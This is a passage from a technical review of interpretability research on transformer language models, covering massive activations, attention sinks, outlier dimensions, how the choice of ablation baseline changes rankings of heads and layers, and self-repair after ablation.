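where both minima are over all possible weights W′. If W is the best choice for the normal model, necessity can't exceed dependence, because W is also one of the options in the suppressed condition. A catastrophic ablation therefore only gives an upper limit on what the task requires. The true cost could be zero if a model trained without massive activations can do the same job in another way.

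Massive activations might also have a function that exists only during training. McClendon and colleagues build on a proposal by Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) that a large norm at a sink token reduces the gradient it accumulates from all the later tokens that attend to it. When Chen and colleagues weakened this flow of gradients directly, massive activations shrank but attention sinks remained. A trained model computes no gradients when it makes predictions, so this function can't explain why zeroing the activations in LLaMA2 does so much harm.

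### Retraining without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, to estimate how much performance models lose without massive activations. The table shows some of their runs. The sink ratio measures how many heads have an attention sink.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
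|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, with only queries and keys normalised at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gates that depend on the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
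| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second normalisation at the output of each block, which limits how much each block can add to the residual stream. It cut the largest activation by 86 per cent and slightly improved perplexity. When the input normalisation applied only to queries and keys, the largest activation was 92, below the threshold of 100 for a massive activation. So a model can match or improve on the standard perplexity without any activations that count as massive by the usual definition.

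The runs also show that massive activations and attention sinks can occur separately. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't shrink the others. The model trained with it had more sinks than the standard one and used the first token differently. The opposite happened when the loss covered only late positions, which produced enormous activations and few sinks. These results are compatible with the effect of deleting massive activations in LLaMA3 8B, where the heads had learned to use a key that those activations produce. Without retraining, the heads had no replacement for that key.

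In some runs, a gate multiplied each head's output by a learned factor. When that factor depended on the current vector, most sinks disappeared. With a fixed gate, the sink ratio was still 42.2 per cent and the largest activation was 1,922. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks substitute for a gate that responds to the input.

The architectural changes may have their own benefits, which could hide a small harm from losing massive activations. But that harm would have to be tiny compared with the damage from zeroing them in LLaMA2.

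### Why further growth adds little

Normalisation can explain why the larger activations in the run without weight decay brought no benefit. Once a coordinate dominates its token's vector, increasing it further barely changes the normalised vector.

If a vector of 4,096 coordinates has one large coordinate with value m and the others together have a length of 64, the large coordinate equals 64m/√(m² + 64²) after normalisation. The table also shows how similar two such vectors would be if their other coordinates were unrelated.

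| Value of m | Large coordinate after normalisation | Cosine similarity of two such vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.9 | 0.71 |
| 520 | 63.5 | 0.985 |
| 3,818 | 63.99 | 0.9997 |
| 12,275 | 64.00 | more than 0.9999 |

An increase from 100 to 520 makes two fairly similar vectors nearly identical, but going from 3,818 to 12,275 changes the large coordinate by less than 0.01, so the heads receive almost the same key as before.

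The final size of these activations therefore depends on how training balances growth against weight decay, as well as on their function. In a 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is now the strength of weight decay, so making the decay four times weaker would roughly double the peak. Chance affects which coordinates become massive. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no top-three coordinates in common.

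### Evidence that suppression has a cost

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, suppressed large activations more directly by capping every value in the residual stream throughout the training of 2-billion-parameter models. Training diverged with a cap of 100 or less. With a cap of 1,000, the model trained less smoothly and ended with a loss of 1.970 instead of 1.964.

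With gates added to the attention blocks, a model with activations capped at only 10 trained successfully, and its loss was 0.003 higher than that of the same gated model without a cap. This agrees with the gated runs of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. A transformer with ordinary attention seems to need some way of switching heads off, and capping its activations without providing another way to do this makes it hard to train.

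A cap applies at every token, so it also restricts outlier dimensions, and even the small remaining drop in performance in the gated model can't be attributed to massive activations alone. The divergence could also come from the optimiser failing to find good weights under a hard cap, even if such weights exist.

Qiu and colleagues found that DynamicTanh raised the loss substantially, while the other group found no such effect. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, DynamicTanh trained stably only at a reduced learning rate and reached a loss of 2.216, compared with 1.964 for the standard model. Adding gates to attention and to the DynamicTanh layers lowered the loss to 1.969. The two groups used different model sizes, data and learning rates, so the reason their results differ is hard to identify.

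Qiu and colleagues report that activations in the residual stream of Qwen3-Next, a released model with gated attention, reach a maximum of only 38.5, so at least one modern model works without massive activations. Findings conflict for GPT-OSS, in which each head has a learned way to attend to nothing. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in it, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found them at the first token.

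### Ledger Residuals

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, interprets a different training experiment as evidence that massive activations are functional. In an ordinary transformer, later blocks read from and write to the same residual stream that produces the final output. If massive activations arise only because one stream serves both purposes, a model with separate streams shouldn't develop them.

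Vemula's architecture, Ledger Residuals, therefore has two streams. Blocks can write to the working stream D and erase from it. They can only add to the protected stream C, and by the end of training the model computes its logits from C alone. After each block, the protected stream updates as

C_next = C + c P(D)

where c is a learned gate between 0 and 1 and P is a learned map that starts as the identity. With suitable settings the architecture reduces to a standard transformer, which makes the comparison cleaner.

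Large coordinates reappeared in the protected stream in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. The table gives the results for the larger models. Relative size is the largest coordinate's average absolute value divided by the median coordinate's. First-token concentration compares the largest coordinate's size at the first token with its average over all tokens. Persistence is the share of layers in which the same coordinate is the largest.

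| Stream | Relative size | First-token concentration | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Standard model with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Ledger, protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Ledger, protected stream with a stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |
| Ledger, working stream | 17.8 | 2.63 | 50% |

The stronger penalty discouraged the model from adding to the protected stream. Vemula expected the feature to fade under this penalty if it was useless. Its relative size fell slightly, but it became more persistent and more concentrated on the first token. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the feature wherever it reads out its answer.

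A simpler explanation is that the protected stream inherits the feature. Everything in C comes from D through a map that starts as the identity, and the largest coordinate is number 22 in both. The working stream still feeds ordinary attention blocks through a normalisation step, so it still meets the conditions that Sun, Canziani and colleagues associate with massive activations. The experiment is good evidence that the double role of the residual stream is not their only cause, but much weaker evidence that the model needs them.

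The models are also an imperfect test of massive activations. In the standard 290-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which is more typical of an outlier dimension. Vemula trained one model per configuration and did not ablate the rebuilt coordinate, so its effect on predictions is unknown. All four configurations at this size reached a similar perplexity, between 55.4 and 57.7, including the standard model with normalised queries and keys, in which the largest coordinate was relatively small and almost absent from the first token.

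## Coordinates that are large at every token

Outlier dimensions, such as the largest coordinate in one of Vemula's standard models, are large at most tokens. Zeroing an outlier dimension changes every token's vector, whereas zeroing a massive activation changes only the vector of the token where it occurs, at the layer where it is zeroed.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied why large models lose accuracy when they run on 8-bit numbers. Their paper, *LLM.int8()*, gave the usual definition of an outlier coordinate as one whose absolute value reaches 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 per cent of token positions. Six per cent is far short of every token, but in models of 6.7 billion parameters or more they found outliers at about 75 per cent of positions. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a version of this rule to LLaMA2 and found 10 outlier coordinates in the 7-billion-parameter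 model and 25 in the 13-billion one, none of which holds massive activations.

In other models, massive activations and outlier dimensions can occur in the same coordinate. Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most others. They also found outlier dimensions without massive activations in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next. The architecture treats all coordinates alike, so it doesn't explain why particular ones grow, and the cause is unsettled. Caples and Neuhaus describe a hypothesis, which Anthropic researchers reached by elimination, that the Adam optimiser causes the growth because it normalises each coordinate's updates separately.

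### BERT Busters

Researchers had already removed 30 to 40 per cent of the weights of models like BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words, without much loss. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, then showed that removing 48 well-chosen parameters could cripple it. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, which computes coordinate j of the output as

yⱼ = γⱼx̂ⱼ + βⱼ

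where x̂ⱼ is the normalised value, γⱼ a learned scaling factor and βⱼ a learned bias. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates where both parameters lay at least three standard deviations from their layer's average, in at least half the layers. BERT-base has two, numbers 308 and 381.

They disabled a dimension by setting its γ and β to zero in all 12 layers. This permanently edits the weights and has the same effect as zeroing that coordinate in every layer's output, at every token of every input. Disabling both dimensions raised BERT-base's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random dimensions raised it to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, disabling two dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

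GPT-2 was much less sensitive, and its loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2 when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one dimension. However, the results aren't directly comparable. GPT-2 normalises before each block, so they instead zeroed the MLP weights that write to the coordinate, which left whatever the embedding and attention blocks had written there. When they disabled six dimensions at once, perplexity rose more than 300-fold, which adds at least 5.7 to the loss.

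BERT could also learn to work without its outlier dimensions. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, disabling both dimensions after fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 27.9 percentage points, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.4.

### Size or location

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether the parameters that matter can be found by size alone. They sorted all the output LayerNorm parameters in BERT-base by size, regardless of coordinate, and zeroed the largest ones, choosing the same number as an outlier dimension contains.

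| Parameters set to zero | Loss with 24 zeroed | Loss with 48 zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Largest scaling factors, with their biases | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest biases, with their scaling factors | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| All of dimension 308 | 3.32 | |
| All of dimension 381 | 2.44 | |
| All of both dimensions | | 4.53 |

Size gives some information about causal importance. Zeroing the 24 parameters with the largest biases raised the loss by 0.91, compared with 0.01 for random ones. Disabling either selection made by size also did more damage than disabling dimension 381, which Kovaleva and colleagues had chosen by size and location together.

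Choosing parameters by size alone misses the most damaging combination. Disabling the 48 largest parameters did little more damage than disabling the 24 largest, but disabling both outlier dimensions raised the loss by 2.23, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects (1.02 and 0.14).

The selections probably overlap, because outlier dimensions are defined partly by their large parameters. But zeroing an outlier dimension covers the same coordinate in every layer. Location may therefore matter partly because, if the coordinate were zeroed in only some layers, the others could write the large value again.

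The experiment has only one baseline. Setting γⱼ to zero and βⱼ to the coordinate's average would have been the equivalent of mean ablation.

### Removing the coordinate or keeping its average

Dettmers and colleagues found similar fragility in larger models. Zeroing at most seven outlier dimensions raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for seven random ones. They also noticed that almost all outliers are either always positive or always negative. Their averages are therefore far from zero, which is when zero and mean ablation disagree most.

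In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) compared removing such a coordinate with replacing it by its average over tokens. In their 1.3-billion-parameter models with ordinary attention, one coordinate had roughly the same large value at all tokens and layers. Removing it from the input to attention raised perplexity by 2,765 per cent, while replacing it with its average raised perplexity by 7.9 per cent. In a model with normalised queries and keys, the increases were 389 and 2.7 per cent. In both models, replacement increased the loss by about 2 per cent as much as removal did. The average over tokens is a fair baseline here because the value is large at all of them.

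Most of the harm came through the queries and keys. Removing the coordinate from these alone raised perplexity by 1,691 per cent in the model without normalised queries and keys, but removing it from the values raised perplexity by only 7.6 per cent. Nazari and colleagues conclude that the coordinate supplies a useful bias to the queries and keys. In a model that replaces attention with a recurrence in which the influence of earlier tokens gradually decays, removing the coordinate raised perplexity by only 9.9 per cent.

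Qiu and colleagues propose that outlier dimensions work mainly by rescaling the other coordinates. In one of their models, coordinate 304 is large at every token, but the learned gain that multiplies it after normalisation falls as low as 0.004, while most gains are close to 1. The coordinate therefore contributes almost nothing itself, but its size still shrinks the others during normalisation.

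To test this, they added a learned vector that multiplies the coordinates just before normalisation, so that a model could produce a large value at that point without storing one in the stream. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954, so the model didn't need a value that large in the stream. Nazari and colleagues edited only the queries and keys. That edit presumably comes after the shared normalisation, where rescaling can't explain the damage, so the two mechanisms may matter to different degrees in different models.

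Knowing that a coordinate is the largest is not enough to predict the effect of removing it. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) removed the single largest coordinate from two models of similar design and tested them on a small set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 83 to 79 per cent. LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in masked text over several steps, fell from 83 per cent to zero and repeated single words. LLaDA's largest coordinate is up to five times the size of the next largest, at all positions, while no coordinate dominates in Llama. Removal therefore moves LLaDA's vectors much further relative to their length. They liken LLaDA's coordinate to a constant bias, but this experiment only removed it and did not test replacing it with a constant.

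### The link to token frequency

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the BERT experiments in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. They found that in BERT and RoBERTa, the size of an outlier coordinate at a token correlates with how common that token was in the training data and with how much attention it receives from other tokens. Disabling the outliers made BERT predict common words more often and rare words less often.

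Disabling a dimension didn't always do more damage in the layers where it was larger. Disabling dimension 381 did the most damage in the middle layers, where it correlated most strongly with token frequency. But Puccetti and colleagues report that disabling dimension 308 did more damage in the later layers, where it was smaller and correlated less with frequency.

To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text. With ordinary text, disabling the worst outlier reduced MNLI accuracy from 79.6 to 66.9 per cent. When they replaced many common tokens with rare ones, it reduced accuracy only from 76.8 to 74.4 per cent. This supports a causal role for frequency, but the altered text also produced a worse model, which could itself have made the drop smaller. For the third model, they cut the number of separator tokens, which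 are very common, about tenfold. Disabling the worst outlier then reduced accuracy more, from 79.2 to 47.4 per cent, so the frequency of separator tokens can't be the whole explanation.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models that predict the next token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size ranked in the top 1 per cent of all activations in that layer. Each model read the first 100 words of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and predicted the first token of the next word. They then set the outliers to zero and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the outliers' average size in standard deviations above the layer's mean.

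| Model | Outlier dimensions | Average size | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with them zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
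| OPT 13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, although it also moved the vectors much less.

The models with the most extreme outliers lost the least accuracy. They have fewer outliers, but they also lost the least accuracy per dimension. At this point in the network, a coordinate adds its value times a learned weight to each token's logit, so its effect depends on those weights as much as on the value. In OPT, the contributions of the four dimensions to the tokens they favour sum to nearly zero.

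In Pythia, the outlier dimensions push predictions towards common words. Zeroing them increased the number of different tokens it predicted across all passages from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the 36 outlier dimensions and zeroed the other 5,084, Pythia predicted 195 different tokens and chose "the" 15,272 times. Accuracy was 4.7 per cent, compared with less than 0.1 per cent when they kept 36 random dimensions.

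The push towards common words hardly depends on context. Whether Pythia predicted "States" correctly or incorrectly, the outlier dimensions raised the logit of "the" by about 5, and the remaining coordinates outweighed them. Macocco and colleagues compare this to a constant term. They didn't try mean ablation, which would probably preserve much of such a term. A model can also favour common words without relying on outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, Pythia already overpredicted "the" and "and", although it had only one outlier dimension and removing it didn't change accuracy.

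Removing outliers makes BERT favour common words more, but makes most of these newer models favour them less. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and selection rules may explain this. The interventions also differ, because Puccetti and colleagues disabled dimensions in every layer, where they can affect attention as well as the final prediction.

### Why large coordinates dominate cosine similarity

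Researchers often compare two activation vectors u and v by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|)

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so a coordinate that is large in both vectors contributes a large term. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed these terms for random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 accounted for at least 99 per cent of the average similarity.

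A coordinate with a large but constant value makes all pairs look similar without changing which pairs look most alike, but one that also varies a lot can determine the ranking. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate from the calculation, the new similarities explained only 2.8 per cent of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer, and 4.6 per cent in BERT's second-to-last layer.

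They then zeroed coordinates one at a time inside the models and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated similarity had almost no effect, even though zeroing a large coordinate is a bigger change than zeroing a small one. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and large coordinates often had more effect than ordinary ones. Kovaleva and colleagues had found that disabling two dimensions raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4, but they disabled them in every layer at once.

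Rescaling a coordinate at the output can change the cosine similarity between tokens without changing the coordinate's effect on the model's predictions. The final normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a gain, and the output matrix multiplies the result by a weight for each vocabulary entry. Suppose we multiply one gain by 100 and divide the corresponding weights by 100, in a model that uses a separate matrix for its input embeddings. The logits depend on the gain and weights only through their product, so they stay the same, and so does the effect of zeroing that coordinate. But the coordinate is now 100 times larger after normalisation and may account for nearly all of the cosine similarity between tokens.

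Timkey and van Schijndel correct for this by standardising each coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This made similarities between words agree better with human judgements in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the largest coordinates also vary greatly. Standardising doesn't measure importance either, because it gives equal weight to a coordinate that decides the answer and one that no later layer uses.

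The remaining distortion is moderate in the newer models that *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) examines. After the mean is subtracted, the largest coordinate accounts on average for about 9 per cent of the variance (1 to 17 per cent, depending on the model), and the largest five together account for about 19 per cent.

Large coordinates can also make layers look redundant. To shrink a model, engineers sometimes look for layers whose output closely resembles their input. In LLaDA-8B, Conzelmann and colleagues found near-identical vectors across more than 15 early layers. Much of that similarity disappeared when they excluded the largest coordinate, although the layers still resembled one another more than Llama's did.

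## How rankings of heads, layers and neurons change with the baseline and with self-repair

Massive activations and outlier dimensions are extreme cases because they are both very large and nearly constant. The output of an ordinary attention head or MLP varies more between inputs, so one might expect different ablation baselines to agree better about its importance. In several studies they do, though sometimes only because of how the researchers chose the components or computed the mean. With any baseline, the rest of the network also responds to the ablation, and this response can hide part of the ablation's effect.

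### Heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson used six methods to ablate each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on indirect object identification, where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They measured each effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal and the ablated predictions. They used counterfactual patching as the point of comparison, which gives a component the value it takes on the same sentence with different, randomly chosen names.

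| Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Average effect | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this one (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual sentences | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

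Of the three ablation methods compared here, zero ablation gives the ranking least like the counterfactual one. It accounts for about 35 per cent of the variance in the counterfactual ranks, compared with about 68 per cent for mean ablation and 82 per cent for optimal ablation. Given how zero and optimal ablation each correlate with the counterfactual ranking, the rank correlation between them can be at most about 0.88.

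The earlier displacement formulas explain part of this pattern. Let C be the mean squared effect of the varying part of a component's output and N that of its constant part. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so it should be proportional to C under mean ablation, 2C under resampling and C + N under zeroing. Doubling every score leaves a ranking unchanged, which fits the nearly equal correlations for mean and resample ablation. The ratios in the last column suggest that, for a typical component, resampling had about 1.9 times the effect of mean ablation, close to the predicted factor of two, and zeroing had about three times the effect. N would then be about twice C, and about two thirds of a typical component's zero-ablation effect would come from the constant part of its output.

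These figures are rough, because a ratio of medians can differ from the median ratio. The averages, which a few very damaging components can dominate, give ratios of only about 1.4 for both methods. But the direction is clear enough. The size of N relative to C varies across components, so adding N to every score changes their ranking.

The linear formulas fail for optimal ablation because they imply that the mean is the best constant. For half of the components, the constants that Li and Janson found did at most a third as much damage as the mean. So most of the damage from mean-ablating those components doesn't come from lost information.

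Effect sizes can also differ greatly between methods whose rankings are highly correlated. For the median component, optimal ablation had 88.9 per cent of the effect of counterfactual patching, but the average effects differed by a factor of more than eight. Some components must therefore harm performance far more when they carry the wrong name than when they carry no name.

Li and Janson prefer counterfactual patching to the other older methods because it comes closest to isolating lost information. But it isn't a neutral standard for judging the other methods because, like optimal ablation, it gives no importance to a constant output. Zero ablation's low correlation is evidence that it measures something different, which may still be what a researcher wants to know.

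The baseline also affects how well a circuit appears to explain a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. When 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections were left intact, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32 per cent lower than the best one under counterfactual patching, 62 per cent lower than the best under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than the best under resampling.

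Earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand for this task and for a second one, in which the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had 29 and 42 per cent lower loss than the handmade ones. Under the other baselines, circuits with fewer connections than the handmade ones had 70 to 85 per cent lower loss, which would suggest that the human analysis had missed most of the mechanism.

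The damage from resampling depends on the prompts. Every prompt in the year task follows one template, so a value from another prompt usually comes from a word with the same role in the sentence. The name task has several templates, so the inserted value often comes from a word with a different role. Li and Janson found that resampling did much more damage on the name task.

### Layers that recall facts

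To find the layers that recall a fact, researchers damage the words that name its subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restore the original output of one or more layers. The score is the fraction of the right answer's lost probability that this recovers. The older version of this method damages the subject with Gaussian noise. Li and Janson compared this noise with an optimised constant in GPT-2 XL. The right answer's average probability was 30.6 per cent with the subject undamaged, 12.3 per cent with noise and 8.7 per cent with the constant.

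The constant separated important layers from unimportant ones much better than noise did. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. The best group therefore recovered about 25 times as much as these middle groups with the constant and about 3 times as much with noise.

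The two methods also identified different layers as important at the subject's tokens. With noise, groups of nine attention layers had slightly positive scores from layer 0 to layer 30, while with the constant, the high scores were in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30.

Li and Janson tested whether the late attention layers of GPT-2 XL need to respond to the input. At the last token, they replaced the output of every attention layer after a chosen layer with an optimised constant and let the MLPs run as usual. When the chosen layer was about layer 35 of 48 or later, the resulting loss was below 0.01. The residual stream's norm is largest in this part of the network, but at the last token a fixed vector works almost as well as what these attention layers add.

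### Where zero and mean ablation agree

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that particular skills depend on. They zeroed random subsets of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, measured accuracy on school mathematics problems each time, and estimated each head's contribution with a regression that sets most contributions to zero.

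Zeroing the five top-ranked heads lowered accuracy by 40.6 percentage points, and setting them to their means lowered it by 36.3. On simple arithmetic the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points, and on general language benchmarks both were 1.0 point. The gaps between the methods are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Zeroing five random heads lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by about 6 points.

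One would expect the two methods to agree on these heads. Two of the heads account for most of the damage, and earlier research found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Their output has to change with the numbers, so most of their effect comes from the part that varies, which both methods remove.

Bair and colleagues chose the five heads by zero ablation and then applied mean ablation to the same heads, so the result doesn't show that a search based on mean ablation would have found them. They also set aside a few "universal heads" whose ablation damaged many tasks at once, and the two baselines are more likely to disagree about these. Zeroing head 31 in the first layer lowered accuracy by 47.0 points on programming tasks and by 13.2 points on general benchmarks. This head attends overwhelmingly to the beginning-of-sequence token, whose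 vector at that depth is the same on every prompt. Its output should therefore be nearly constant, and mean ablation should barely change it. If so, the head would rank near the top for programming under zero ablation and near the bottom under mean ablation.

Li and Subramani found similar agreement for whole circuits. They took circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and measured how much ablating each circuit lowered accuracy on each task. They used zero ablation first, then mean ablation, with means computed separately for each position over altered versions of the prompts. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 over the 180 combinations of model, circuit and task. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on which of two selection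 methods had chosen the neurons.

The average harm beyond that of random ablation also differed little between zero and mean ablation. It was 56 per cent of normal accuracy under zero ablation and 59 per cent under mean ablation for the first method's circuits of heads and MLPs. Its neuron circuits showed 49 per cent under both. The differences were largest for the neuron circuits that the second method found in the two Llama models, where the excess harm was 48 per cent under zero ablation and 39 per cent under mean ablation in one model, and 49 and 36 per cent in the other.

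Two aspects of the design make agreement more likely. First, Li and Subramani chose the components with variants of attribution patching, which give a score of zero to a component whose output is large but constant. The components most likely to cause disagreement could therefore not enter a circuit. Second, some circuits were so large that removing them was bound to do great damage. In Gemma-2-2B, one method's circuits for individual prompts contained, on average, at least 20 of the model's 26 MLPs. A high correlation across removals that range from harmless to disastrous is weak evidence of how single components rank within a circuit.

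*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* tested 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, the researchers selected the 1 per cent of residual stream coordinates, across all layers, whose absolute values differed most consistently in one direction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these coordinates and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Across the 67 phenomena, the drops in this rate under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

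The experiment used a single mean for each model, averaged over all coordinates in all layers. Positive and negative values cancel in such an average, and in the five models with the highest correlations it was only about 0.00001 to 0.0001 in absolute size. A coordinate that always equals 50 moves by about 50 whether one sets it to zero or to 0.0001. Zero and mean ablation were therefore practically the same in these models, and a correlation near 1 was almost inevitable. By the displacement formulas, the two ablations should agree when a component's own mean, m, is close to zero, but this result doesn't show what would happen if each coordinate were set to its own mean.

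In GPT-2 XL the average was often clearly different from zero. Such an average can be further from an ordinary coordinate's usual value than zero is, and "mean" ablation then changes that coordinate more than zeroing does. The results for random coordinates are consistent with this. Averaged over the seven models, ablating random coordinates lowered performance by 1.68 percentage points under zero ablation and 5.82 under mean ablation. Ablating the selected coordinates lowered it by 7.61 and 7.88 points, respectively. The gap between selected and random coordinates therefore shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1, even though the effect of ablating the selected coordinates hardly changed.

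One can estimate whether the choice between zero and a component's own mean is likely to matter, without running any ablation, by comparing the size of the mean, m, with the standard deviation. If m is a third of the standard deviation, the root-mean-square distance that zeroing moves the component is only about 5 per cent greater than under mean ablation. If m is three times the standard deviation, the distance is more than three times as great. The choice also matters less when every plausible replacement would ruin the model's performance, as when most of its MLPs are removed.

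### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect depends on its size in a simple way. If a head adds the vector c to the final token's residual stream, its direct effect on the logit of the correct next token is

direct effect = w · c / S = |w| |c| cos θ / S

Here w is the output matrix's column for that token, with the learned gains included, S is the divisor in the final normalisation, and θ is the angle between w and c. The formula leaves out constant terms. If the angle is fixed and c is a small part of the stream, doubling the length of c doubles the direct effect. But a vector of length 1 along w has a larger direct effect than a vector of length 10 at right angles to w, which has none.

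One ordinary forward pass is enough to compute the direct effects of all components. These effects have an implicit baseline of zero, because they compare each component's contribution with no contribution. A head that always raises the logit of "the" by the same amount therefore has a positive direct effect whenever "the" is correct, even though its contribution to that logit does not depend on the context.

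The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the head and lets the rest of the network recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it removes this contribution. The logit would fall by 0.5 if the rest of the network did not respond. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

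### Compensation by later layers

Researchers first noticed self-repair while studying indirect object identification, where they found the backup heads mentioned earlier. McGrath and colleagues (2023) studied it on factual prompts by ablating whole layers, and named it the Hydra effect. They found no clear correlation between a layer's direct effect and how much the output changed when that layer was ablated.

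Rushing and Nanda suspected that ablating a whole layer was too drastic and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. They resample-ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training data. For many heads, the correct logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. They then looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and found self-repair in the later layers of models of several families and sizes.

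The repair was usually incomplete, and it was no more regular for single heads than for whole layers. In Pythia-410M, two heads seemed well compensated on average, but the amount of repair varied widely from token to token. Another head had substantial direct effects that had no clear relationship to the effects of ablating it. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the original contribution, so the correct logit rose after ablation. A ranking of heads by direct effect can therefore differ considerably from a ranking by total effect, and no fixed correction converts one into the other.

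One source of self-repair is erasure, in which MLPs cancel part of what earlier components have written. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit and an MLP then cancels 0.6 of it. Removing the head also removes the MLP's cancellation, so the logit falls by only 0.4. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.6, although no other component has replaced the head's output. The head's net contribution to the normal run was 0.4, so the total effect is the better description of that run in this example.

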